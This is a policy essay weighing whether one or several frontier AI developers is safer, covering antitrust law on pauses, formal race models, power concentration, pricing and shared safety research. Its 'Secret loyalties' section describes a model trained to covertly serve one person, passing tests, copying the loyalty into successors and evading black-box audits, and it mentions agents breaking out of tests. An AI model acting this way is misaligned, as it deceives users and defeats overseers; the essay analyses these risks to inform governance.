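A developer may pause on its own without breaking American antitrust law, but agreeing with competitors to pause is much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms, but condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a promise not to develop or release new models could count as limiting output.

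Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead says a court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company that tested this in court could face years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

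The features that would make a pause effective also increase its legal risk. If each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which halts their work when a model fails a test, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact between developers. If they promise one another to stop, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks the deal, their agreement is itself evidence against them. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring.

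Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed an exemption instead. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about serious AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, even though its sponsors present it mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. The risks the bill covers include AI that helps make biological weapons, escapes human control or improves itself in a way that risks either.

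The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they slowed down, but would not need its permission. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists Google as a supporter and says that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. But the bill's clause on those practices applies to sharing information and doesn't mention agreements to slow down. A sham agreement would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a court would have to work out what the companies intended. The public would have trouble checking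 their intentions because the bill keeps the notices secret. Extending the clause to agreements to slow down would be an easy improvement.

Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Another Lawfare article suggests a narrower remedy, in which the antitrust agencies would promise in published guidance to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This guidance would reassure companies more about joint testing than about a joint pause, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

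The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee when its sponsors introduced it on July 23 (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) records the same step for the House companion bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

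Antitrust law does far less to stop a developer that comes to dominate on its own. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a firm from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but it doesn't forbid having one. In the Grinnell case of 1966, the Supreme Court distinguished shutting out rivals from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A monopolist may even charge high prices. European law similarly prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position but allows it to reach one by competing well.

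In the Google search case, the court ruled against Google for paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default, not for being popular. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some data with competitors and barred exclusive contracts, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. A dominant AI developer would face similar legal trouble if it locked up cloud capacity, forced customers into exclusive contracts or bought its closest rival. If it only trained better models each year and used them to build the next ones, antitrust agencies would have very little basis for a case against it.

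## The case for one leading developer

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would welcome one dominant developer. They argue that a single leader would feel less pressure to cut corners, have time to be careful, create fewer chances for disaster, and be easier to protect and supervise. Each argument applies differently to a market winner that still has rivals than to a centralised project that has absorbed them.

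### How rivalry can lower safety

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every other developer would too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. If both men meant it, competition is making their companies move faster than they would choose to without rivals.

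*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

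A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is the teams' *enmity*. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters a lot in the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

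s = μ / (en)

More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The table gives the model's results for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows it is weak takes few precautions, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so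 Δ/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without losing.

A leader that is twice as far ahead can be twice as careful, until it reaches complete safety, however many teams are behind it. In this case, extra teams add risk only by making a close second more likely. The model therefore supports one team having a clear lead, which doesn't require the others to drop out.

Halving enmity to 0.5 also lowers the risk with three fully informed teams, from 53 to 32 percent. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is very unlikely to beat four others.

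If any team could make its AI completely safe by going slowly, the risk with only one team would be zero, because it would have no rival to beat. But no developer knows how to make its AI completely safe, so even a patient monopolist could cause a disaster through ignorance. A monopolist could also hurry for other reasons, such as wanting profits sooner.

### What later models change

The finding about information is the least robust. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck plays a part, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. Public knowledge of capabilities then usually makes the race safer than private knowledge, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less. Private knowledge is safer only when a small lead nearly decides the outcome.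 That doesn't seem true of AI, where the lead has changed hands often, so openness about capabilities probably reduces risk at present.

The finding about the number of competitors has held up better. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of it goes into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win. In markets with few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. A government might therefore gain a lot by reducing the number of developers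 from many to a few, even if it doesn't reduce it to one.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates the probability of a catastrophe in a scenario where AI automates AI research. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In this scenario, the probability is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. It falls to 6 percent if the labs together set one speed to maximise their joint value. By the same formula, a lone lab would also choose that speed, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the losses itself.

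These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The slow path is also hard to believe. Labs on it use 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research and take nearly six years to complete a transition that racing labs finish in 18 months. They can move this slowly in the model because Gan leaves the revenue they earn along the way out of their calculations.

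The prize for being first may matter more than the number of labs. If three labs remain but speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. The prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and moving together, though this is an average, because the share depends on whether one removes the prize or the competing labs first. Making it less valuable to be first could therefore achieve much of what a monopoly would. In Gan's ideal case, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and all of them slow to the joint pace. In practice, publication would come late and would also reach foreign rivals.

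Two firms can sometimes restrain each other without any such change. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, a monopolist keeps developing until the added risk of disaster exceeds the growth in its profits. For example, it continues if another month of work adds 2 percent to its future profits and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster. Two rivals go at least as far as the monopolist would, because each also wants to avoid falling behind. But if each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out slowly or distrust each other, they may race until a disaster happens.

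In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then let the firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, mutual restraint is stable and racing is not. Restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their internal models, as real developers do. The case for one developer instead of two is therefore weakest when the danger is obvious and progress is visible, and strongest when neither is true. Even then, the monopolist in these models isn't especially cautious by anyone else's standards, because it weighs only its own lost profits against the risk.

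### Whether rivals also compete on safety

Competition can push developers towards safety as well as away from it. Forethought expects rivals to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators is a small example.

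Competition encourages safety only when customers can notice a risk and avoid it by switching developers. A business soon notices if an AI agent deletes its files, and it can switch to a more reliable one. But it can't notice a small chance of a catastrophe, and switching wouldn't protect it from one that affected everyone. Competition should therefore produce dependable products and some visible safety work, but few expensive delays.

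A developer might also slow its rivals by going slowly itself. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors told the Harris School that if one developer convincingly commits to a safer pace, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the number of developers. When one of N similar developers slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving developer is worth without it. Two developers always meet this condition. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times. Rivals are therefore easier to slow when there are fewer of them, which is a reason to prefer two developers to five but not one to two.

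### What a merger would do to the race with China

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Merging all Western developers would end most of the first race but might intensify the second.

Supporters of a merger reply that a bigger American lead would ease the race with China. Pooling Western compute could speed up the American project enough that it could slow down when its systems became dangerous. Forethought accepts this logic but lists several things that could keep a merger from widening the lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers, try harder to steal American models, or take drastic steps such as blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

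The size of China's response matters a great deal. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and a merger makes them 20 percent faster for two years.

- If China carries on as before, it ends up almost 12 months behind.
- If China merges its developers too and gains the same 20 percent, it ends up just under six months behind.
- If bureaucracy cancels the American gain while China still gets its 20 percent, the lead shrinks to less than two months.

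China's shortage of advanced chips makes the last case unlikely, because a merger doesn't create more chips. But a Chinese programme could concentrate the chips China has, so the first case is also optimistic.

A longer lead isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states and shows that a follower's behaviour depends on its hostility and its distance from the leader. A follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close will cut corners on safety for a chance to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. An American merger that made China feel more threatened without leaving it far behind could produce this situation.

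Politics could also stop the United States from using whatever lead it gained to pause. If a president had justified the merger as the way to beat China, pausing at the critical moment would look like giving up. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race between the two countries, though it acknowledges that China may lack the compute to respond. A company that came to lead through the market would be less provocative, because it would look like a successful business rather than a national weapons programme, but it would also do less to lengthen the American lead.

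### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

A safety-conscious developer with a lead could use the extra time to move carefully. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted by AI Impacts, speculated that DeepMind once hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place, under careful people who could check their work at leisure, but no developer ever got that far ahead.

A delay helps only if researchers learn how to make AI safer in the meantime. Otherwise, it just prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. In Gan's scenario, letting three labs delay together by up to 12 months cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent because safety research continues during the delay.

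Some experimental evidence suggests that being ahead makes people more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also much more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

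The result about position is weak. The researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Unsafe players also endangered only their own winnings, whereas a reckless AI developer endangers everyone.

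OpenAI's record is a more realistic test, since OpenAI has had the longest lead so far. It spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That July it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, by which time an Anthropic model had overtaken GPT-4. OpenAI evidently used some of its lead for safety, but it rejected calls for a six-month pause even though it was in a better position to pause than any other developer.

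Anthropic's rules link caution to having a lead. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced a policy that required the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

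This reasoning applies the case for a clear leader, a position Anthropic would like to hold. The condition would rarely be met, since the leading American developers were a few weeks or months apart in 2026. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. According to GovAI, the company complained that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force a costly pause. The new condition gives it a similar reason to describe its lead as small.

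The company can also change the rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence that accompanied the February revision, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But its author admits that the company let people think of the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". By July the policy had reached version 3.4, which still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

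In practice, Anthropic has been more cautious than the condition requires. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it was roughly level with OpenAI. A careful developer evidently doesn't need a long lead to delay by weeks, but it probably needs one to delay by the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and no developer has had a lead that long.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." This would have turned a narrow lead into a clear one when a clear lead was most useful. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

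OpenAI has never acted on the promise. In April 2026 it published new principles that, according to Euronews (2026), don't mention stepping aside and describe the company as a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. The old charter was still online in June, so OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn it. But a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales and investors to repay is very unlikely to stop competing because a rival is ahead and well-intentioned.

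### Fewer chances of disaster

Even if rivalry didn't affect how careful developers were, each extra project might be another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the causes are independent, the probability that n projects all avoid one is 0.9ⁿ. If the causes are completely shared, either every project fails or none does, so extra projects add no risk. The middle column assumes a 5 percent chance that a shared cause makes every project fail, plus a separate risk at each project that brings its total to 10 percent.

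| Projects | Independent causes | Half of the risk shared | Fully shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 28% | 10% |

Developers use the same basic model design, hire one another's researchers and read the same safety papers. If the usual ways of aligning a model stop working once it is smarter than the people checking it, they will probably stop working at every company. But each company makes its own decisions about security, testing and release, and a badly configured test at one company doesn't cause one at another.

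Even when projects share a weakness, adding more of them can raise the total risk. If every car has the same faulty brakes, more cars still mean more crashes. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the standard safety methods are sound and no project is in danger, and a 50 percent chance that they are flawed and each project independently has a 20 percent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 10 percent with one project and about 24 percent with three. It would stay at 10 percent only if the flaw caused a disaster either at every project or at none.

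Treating developers' risks as independent is therefore more accurate for accidents and misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents break out of tests in 2026, which suggests a common weakness, but the two incidents did separate damage. For a loss of control over AI far more capable than people, it is more accurate to assume shared causes, because a basic flaw would probably cause any developer that went ahead to fail. People who make this argument usually have that disaster in mind, so the figures of 27 and 41 percent exaggerate how much safer a single project would be.

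The calculation also assumes that a merged project would be no more dangerous than each of the projects it replaced. With their combined chips, it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner and run far more copies of its models. If half of the risk is shared, a merged project with a risk above 19 percent would be worse than three separate ones at 10 percent each. Less pressure to race could instead bring its risk below 10 percent. In one version of Gan's model, each lab poses a fixed amount of danger at a given speed. Individual labs can slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose with every lab he added, up to five.

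A Western merger would leave Chinese developers in place. If three American and three Chinese developers each carried an independent 10 percent risk, merging the Americans would lower the total risk from 47 to 34 percent. A company that won in the market would reduce the number of projects even less, since its rivals could reach the same capabilities a few months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous the more its loser can affect safety, and a losing company that still trains and sells models can affect it a lot.

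### Fewer models to steal, fewer firms to supervise

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards or paying to train it. When several developers have nearly equal models, a thief needs to break into only the least protected one. If three developers each had an independent 20 percent chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft would be 49 percent.

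A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would probably also get the best protection the US government can offer. But Forethought points out that a single project would be a more valuable target, and that foreign governments might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. In the example, more determined attackers would have to raise the single project's risk of theft from 20 to 49 percent before the merger made theft more likely overall.

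A larger project also has more weak points, since any employee with access to the weights could leak them and a spy could get into any building. Merging three companies doesn't reduce the number of people with access or the number of buildings unless the new project restricts access or closes some offices. If the project grew much bigger than the three companies combined, it could be easier to break into than they were.

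A merger would probably protect models better against some thieves than others. Better defences would keep out criminals and small states, whose abilities wouldn't grow just because the target was more valuable. China has far greater resources, and a more valuable target would give it more reason to use them. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from getting them. It also thinks the government could protect several companies well enough, either by supplying the security itself or by requiring it. Companies would have a strong incentive to comply if they couldn't sell their models otherwise. Security is therefore a fairly weak reason to merge, provided the government acts in time.

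Regulators could concentrate their supervision on a single developer. If only 60 people were qualified to inspect frontier models, they could all work at one project instead of splitting into three teams of 20. They might also get fuller access. Outside evaluators have had trouble getting it partly because companies guard trade secrets from one another, and a sole developer would have no domestic rival to guard them from. But inspectors would lose the chance to compare developers. If one company says a safety test is impossible and another already runs it, the regulator knows the test can be done. With a single project, the regulator would depend much more on what the project's own staff said.

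### Who would choose the leader

All four arguments are more attractive if the leader is careful, and nobody can be sure that it will be.

This objection is weaker than it appears against the argument about chances of disaster. Suppose that two careful developers each have a 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, a reckless one has a 30 percent risk, and the causes are independent. With all three, the total risk is 37 percent. If one were picked at random to be the only developer, the risk would average 13 percent. Even if the reckless one were picked, the risk would be 30 percent, which is still below 37 percent because the total for all three already includes the reckless developer's risk. Removing the other two would increase the risk only if they had been restraining the reckless one, or if being alone made it more dangerous, for example because it could abuse its power.

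The objection is much stronger against the hope that a leader will spend its lead on safety. A reckless leader might use a one-year lead to build a two-year lead. In a market, customers and investors decide who leads, mostly by judging products and profits. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the players who won had on average made more unsafe choices than the players who lost, because unsafe choices were faster. Real developers have other ways to get ahead, but customers have no particular reason to pick the most careful one. The losers in a market would also stay in business, so the calculation about a sole developer wouldn't apply.

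A centralised project does let a government appoint the director, write the safety rules and decide whose methods to use before any training begins. The government could also replace a reckless director, which a company's customers can't do. But whoever held office at the time would make these choices, and the next president could reverse them. A government that merged its developers to beat China would also be inclined to appoint someone who promised to move fast. In 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, so an American project founded under him would be unlikely to start with a cautious mandate.

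A government could also set up a careful developer and leave the private ones alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public competitor can improve outcomes in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by taking more care. The Harris School says Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. But to influence the leaders, a public developer would have to keep up with them, and Anthropic alone spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

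## The case for several leading developers

The main reason to want several leading developers is that a sole leader might turn out to be reckless or hungry for power, and by then nobody else might be able to stop it. Several developers would probably also sell AI more cheaply, try more ways of making it safe, and leave the world less dependent on any one of them.

### How a single project gains power

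In October 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the AI race could end. In one, a single developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and cuts its rivals off from computing hardware. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He reportedly also said that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. He may well have meant both, since fear that a rival will dominate gives OpenAI a good reason to race.

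Merging the Western developers could concentrate power in a similar way. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, expect it to do so through several mechanisms:

- The project would control the chips, money and researchers that several companies now divide among themselves.
- Fewer outsiders would know enough to spot malpractice, and no competitor could win customers by exposing it.
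- The project could keep its best systems to itself, because it wouldn't have to sell them to keep up with anyone.
- It would grow closer to the US government. There is only one president, who can be far more involved in one project than in five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and each would become less independent of the other.

A single project could gain a large lead over the public by withholding its best systems. If it released each model a year after finishing it, then at the current pace of progress its own AI would score about 14 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the AI available to the public, and could handle tasks about seven times as long.

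A government could try to prevent these dangers by forbidding the project to lobby, advertise or invest in media companies, making it publish what its systems can do, and letting many firms sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive, whereas these limits would be policies, which are easier to reverse. They also ask what would stop a project from ignoring the limits once it had huge amounts of power.

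Some powerful institutions, such as central banks, have mostly kept to their mandates for decades without competitors. But a legislature can rewrite a central bank's mandate, and the bank can't resist. A project whose AI was far better than anything its overseers had might be able to resist, so the example of central banks is reassuring only while the project is too weak to do so.

### What sole possession does to its holders

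Critics of a single project also worry about how power would change its leaders. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, refuse to work with them or replace them. The leaders of a project that no longer needed customers or allies would feel much less of this pressure, even if they started with good intentions. The job would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Even conscientious leaders might do terrible things and tell themselves that the alternative was less safe.

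In a stronger version of this argument, sole possession is wrong even if the holder never abuses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. If one organisation could overpower everyone else, their way of life would similarly depend on its permission.

The objection would be weaker if voters in many countries had approved the project and could oversee it, because it would then be more legitimate than one that a company or government simply started. But voters would need time to understand what they were approving, and they might not have much if AI progress accelerated rapidly. Having several projects would reduce the problem but not end it, because most people would still depend on the restraint of organisations they didn't control.

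### Secret loyalties

A coup usually needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing these people's jobs. A small group might use AI that openly obeys the group's leader, keep exclusive access to the most powerful systems, or build AI that only appears to serve its users.

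A model of that last kind has a *secret loyalty*, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as advancing the interests of a particular person or group without disclosing it to users, operators or auditors. Suppose the head of a sole developer has a few trusted engineers train such a loyalty into its best model. The model behaves normally in tests, so the army and the civil service adopt it. The developer also uses the model to build its successor, and the model inserts the same loyalty. Eventually much of the state could run on systems that would act in one person's interests in a crisis.

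Having several developers could make this plan fail at several points. The army could buy from more than one developer, so that its systems did not all share the same loyalty, and use one company's AI to check another's. Rivals also have the experts and computing power to test each other's models, and a commercial reason to publish any problems they find. An employee who discovered the plot could expose it and still find work in the field.

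Outsiders have already caught a model deferring to its owner. The paper on secret loyalties says that a deployed frontier model systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model is almost certainly xAI's Grok 4, which users in July 2025 saw searching for Elon Musk's posts. The company said it hadn't intended this, and changed the model's instructions. The case shows the value of public access more than the value of rival developers, because ordinary users noticed the searches, which Grok displayed on screen.

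A deliberate loyalty would be much harder to find. The same paper reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that evade *black-box* auditing, in which the auditor can only question the model and read its answers. In a 2025 experiment, four teams examined a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Only the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed to find it.

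A competitor who buys access to a model is in the same position as that fourth team, and can't test a model that its owner uses only internally. Competition alone is therefore a rather weak defence against secret loyalties. It would be much stronger if a regulator let experts from rival companies inspect one another's weights and training records, but companies would resist that to protect their trade secrets.

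More developers also mean more people who might attempt a coup. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the leaders of any one developer would try to seize power. With three developers, the chance that at least one tries is about 14 percent. Three developers are then safer than one only if the other developers, or a government with their help, would stop at least 65 percent of attempts. That seems plausible while the developers are a few months apart, since the plotters' AI would face rival AI that is almost as capable, but much less plausible once one developer is far ahead.

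### Access and price

A developer with close rivals has an incentive to sell its best systems fairly soon and at a price customers will accept. Hadshar and Davidson consider this incentive very strong and expect a single project to lack it. They are thinking mainly of future systems that could let people shape their lives in ways that aren't possible today, rather than chatbots. People without access to those systems would be much less able to look after their own interests.

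Recent price cuts fit this argument. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent, from $10 to $2 per million tokens read and from $40 to $8 per million written. Google was then charging $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 2.5 points lower on Epoch's index. That November, six days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third the price of Opus 4.1. Both cuts were part of the wider fall in prices that the OECD measured.

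Prices would have fallen somewhat under a monopoly too, because AI became cheaper to run. OpenAI attributed its price cut for o3 to more efficient software for serving the model. How much of such a saving reaches customers depends on competition and on how customers respond to prices. Suppose the cost of serving a million tokens falls from $20 to $4.

| Seller | Old price | New price | Fall in price |
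|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors who charge what it costs | $20 | $4 | 80% |
| Monopolist whose sales fall steadily to zero as the price rises to $100 | $60 | $52 | 13% |
| Monopolist whose best price is always twice its cost | $40 | $8 | 80% |

So prices could fall by 80 percent even under a monopoly, although customers would still pay more than under competition. Better evidence that competition lowers prices is that developers cut theirs when rivals with similar models were charging less. Some of today's prices are low because investors are covering losses, and those prices may not last.

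Customers are trying to stay free to switch models. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported in spring 2026 that IT departments were avoiding long-term commitments to any one model, and that several Wall Street banks were focusing on offering employees more than one. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said a single dominant developer would be the bigger worry, partly because public bodies have to compare suppliers on price and compliance with their rules. The investor would profit if both companies did well, but the point about public purchasing is sound.

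For ordinary uses such as programming, medicine and education, competition is a much more reliable way to get people good, cheap AI than regulating a monopolist. A government could regulate the monopolist's prices, as it does with electricity networks, but the regulator would have to know the fair price of a product that changes every few months, and it couldn't easily order the company to invent a better one.

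The argument is weaker for hacking and biology, where wide access is the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their most dangerous systems despite competition, but a company that loses customers because of such limits has a reason to loosen them. A sole developer would find it easier to restrict access, whether for good or bad reasons.

### More attempts at making AI safe

Nobody knows which methods, if any, will keep AI safe once it is much more capable than people. Several developers can try different methods. If each of three developers has an independent 40 percent chance of finding one that works, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 percent.

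One success isn't enough if the other two developers carry on with methods that don't work. The table shows how the chance that all three end up with a working method depends on the chance that a developer without one adopts a method another has found.

| Chance of adopting another developer's method | Chance that all three have a working method |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 67% |
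| 100% | 78% |

A single project with the same 40 percent chance of finding a method that works would do better than three developers that shared nothing. Three developers do better only if each is at least 61 percent likely to adopt a method that works for another developer.

The 78 percent figure is also correct only if the attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the field's current ideas are basically right. If they are, each developer has an 80 percent chance of success, and if they aren't, everyone fails. Each developer still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 50 percent, so three attempts are only slightly better than one.

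New companies might make the attempts more varied. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 research start-ups that raised a combined $23 billion over two years. A few have unusual safety goals. Conjecture, for example, has investigated systems with bounded abilities that reason in ways people can follow. Only slightly more than half of the 29 had published any code, so others can't yet build on much of this work. A small company also can't be sure its method will work on a frontier model unless a frontier developer helps test it.

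A single project could also pursue several methods. The Manhattan Project tried different ways of enriching uranium at the same time because nobody knew which would work. If one AI project funded three truly separate safety teams, it would have the same 78 percent chance and could order everyone to use whichever method worked. However, one management would choose which teams to fund. When OpenAI disbanded its team on controlling superhuman AI in 2024, Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, moved to Anthropic and continued the work there. If OpenAI had been the only developer, disbanding the team could have ended that work.

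### How far developers share safety work

Developers have shared some important methods. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers jointly published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. The method made chatbots much more useful, so developers had a commercial reason to adopt it, and most later did. A method that only made a model slower or more expensive would probably spread less easily.

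Direct cooperation is less common. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, so close competitors can find each other's faults when both agree to it. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a paper urging developers to preserve their ability to monitor a model's written reasoning.

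A developer that publishes a result may leave out things others need to use it, such as the training data, the failed experiments or the details of a safeguard, to protect a commercial secret or avoid helping attackers. Outsiders can't tell how much safety research stays unpublished. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fierce competition may distort what developers are willing to spend on responsible development, and recommends that they coordinate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom.

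So developers seem likely to adopt methods that require few resources or improve their products, and much less likely to adopt ones that delay them by months. The argument from more attempts is therefore fairly good for the first kind of method, but for the second it depends on a regulator that can make every developer use what one of them has found.

### When one developer fails

Customers of a sole developer have no alternative if it goes bankrupt, suffers a serious breach or loses its government's permission to operate. A smaller disruption happened in June 2026, when the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model and the company temporarily closed access to the model, according to the Russian edition of Inc. magazine. Customers who needed a powerful model could still use OpenAI's or Google's.

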